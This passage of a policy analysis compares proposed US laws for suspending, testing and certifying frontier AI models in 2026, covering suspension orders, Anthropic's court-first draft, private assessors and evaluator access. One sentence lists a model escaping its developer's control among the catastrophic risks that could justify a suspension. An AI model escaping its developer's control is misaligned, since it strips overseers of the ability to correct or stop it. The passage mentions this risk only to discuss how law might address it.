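The bill deals well with the question of what counts as the same model. Unless the Secretary chose otherwise, an order would cover fine-tuned copies and later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs. An order would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to repeat the suspension of Fable 5 under export controls, though officials could still give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

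The size thresholds are a weaker part of the bill because officials could raise them but not lower them. If a better training method let a small company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover the model.

### Persuading a judge first

Anthropic's draft bill has similar thresholds for a catastrophe, but the Commerce Department would need a judge's agreement to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend the model. No incident that leading developers have recently disclosed did damage on that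 scale.

Even if a test showed that a new model could break into half of the replica hospital networks used in the test, the Commerce Department would still have to convince the judge that someone was likely to use the model this way soon and that the damage would be large enough. If the judge found the evidence insufficient, the model would stay on sale.

If developers had to show that their models were safe, the company would have to convince a regulator that such an attack was unlikely. It would lack the same evidence, so the model would stay off the market. Another hacking test would not settle the case for either side, because both lack information about criminals.

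The best argument for Anthropic's version is that a judge offers some protection against officials who dislike a company, and Anthropic has more experience with such officials than most companies do. But Anthropic sells the models that its draft would make hard to stop. Khan describes the company's June proposal as a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block deployments that failed. Under the November draft, a failed test alone wouldn't be enough to block a deployment.

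By September, the Senate negotiators had chosen a different order. Stan reports that the government would block a model first, and the company could then challenge the decision in court. Developers would also have a duty of care, meaning that they must design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government should have, and they disagreed about who would run the tests.

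### Private certificates

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that a standards body should do the testing. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision and charges them fees. Under the proposal, which Marcus quotes in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, developers would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

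That second stage would be an approval regime run by a private body. The plan would sensibly try out the tests before giving them legal force, but someone would have to decide when they were good enough, and developers would have a reason to keep finding faults in them. Marcus welcomes the plan as long as the body is transparent and independent. A reader's comment under his post points out that good tests may have to be secret and keep changing, which could look unaccountable.

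Dean Ball, one of the two scholars who proposed regulating companies instead of models, suggested voluntary certification for developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorized by the government would certify developers, who in return would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. California's SB 813, which did not become law in 2025, would similarly have given certified developers a defence in some injury cases.

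Society gives up less by protecting certified developers from lawsuits when the feared harm is very large, because a developer couldn't pay for such a disaster anyway. Victims of ordinary harms give up more. Someone who lost their savings to a fraud, for example, could lose the right to sue a careless developer because a private body had certified it. Certifiers might also compete for customers by being lenient, unless the government withdrew authorization from those that did.

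The FRONTIER Act would also use private assessors, but it would require the largest developers to hire one and would not protect them from lawsuits in return. It would protect the licensed assessors instead. A person injured in a catastrophe could sue an assessor only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it with clear and convincing evidence.

### Who pays the tester, and what the tester sees

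Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its assessor. For the annual compliance audit, neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. An assessor also needs a government licence, and to get one it must show that it is independent of the AI industry.

Assessors will find it hard to stay independent because they would have so few clients. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed assessor. Perhaps five companies qualify, so an assessor that lost one as a client would lose much of its income. Khan suggests that with so few developers, the government could do the assessments itself, faster and more independently. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

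The FRONTIER Act gives assessors one strong reason to be candid. An assessor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. It might therefore list every flaw it could find, even those it thought trivial. The government would also receive the report at the same time as the developer, whereas OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before anyone outside could read it.

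Access varies even within the Act. Developers must let annual auditors see all the records and systems they reasonably need, but may forbid them to take notes or copy anything. Restrictions on the licensed assessors, by contrast, must be narrow, and the assessors' reports must describe any material limits on access. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA full access, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

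In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman quickly made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Evaluators who work inside a company could notice a problem months before any release. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, and is most likely to want to if the evaluators find something embarrassing.

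### Congress on 4 December 2026

Congress had passed none of these bills by 4 December. The Associated Press reported that day that lawmakers hadn't agreed on whether a federal law should override state rules. Any bill that doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes even if united. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. A new House caucus on AI safety has 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

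More testing proposals are coming. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes one from Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process for testing and verifying models.

The argument over state law could delay all of them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the FRONTIER Act is meant to override laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. As introduced, the bill sets no later date for the override, so it would take effect on enactment, but large developers would have at least a year to publish their first federal safety frameworks. Khan had warned about this kind of gap in OpenAI's blueprint. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to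 override only state laws that are less strict, and that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.
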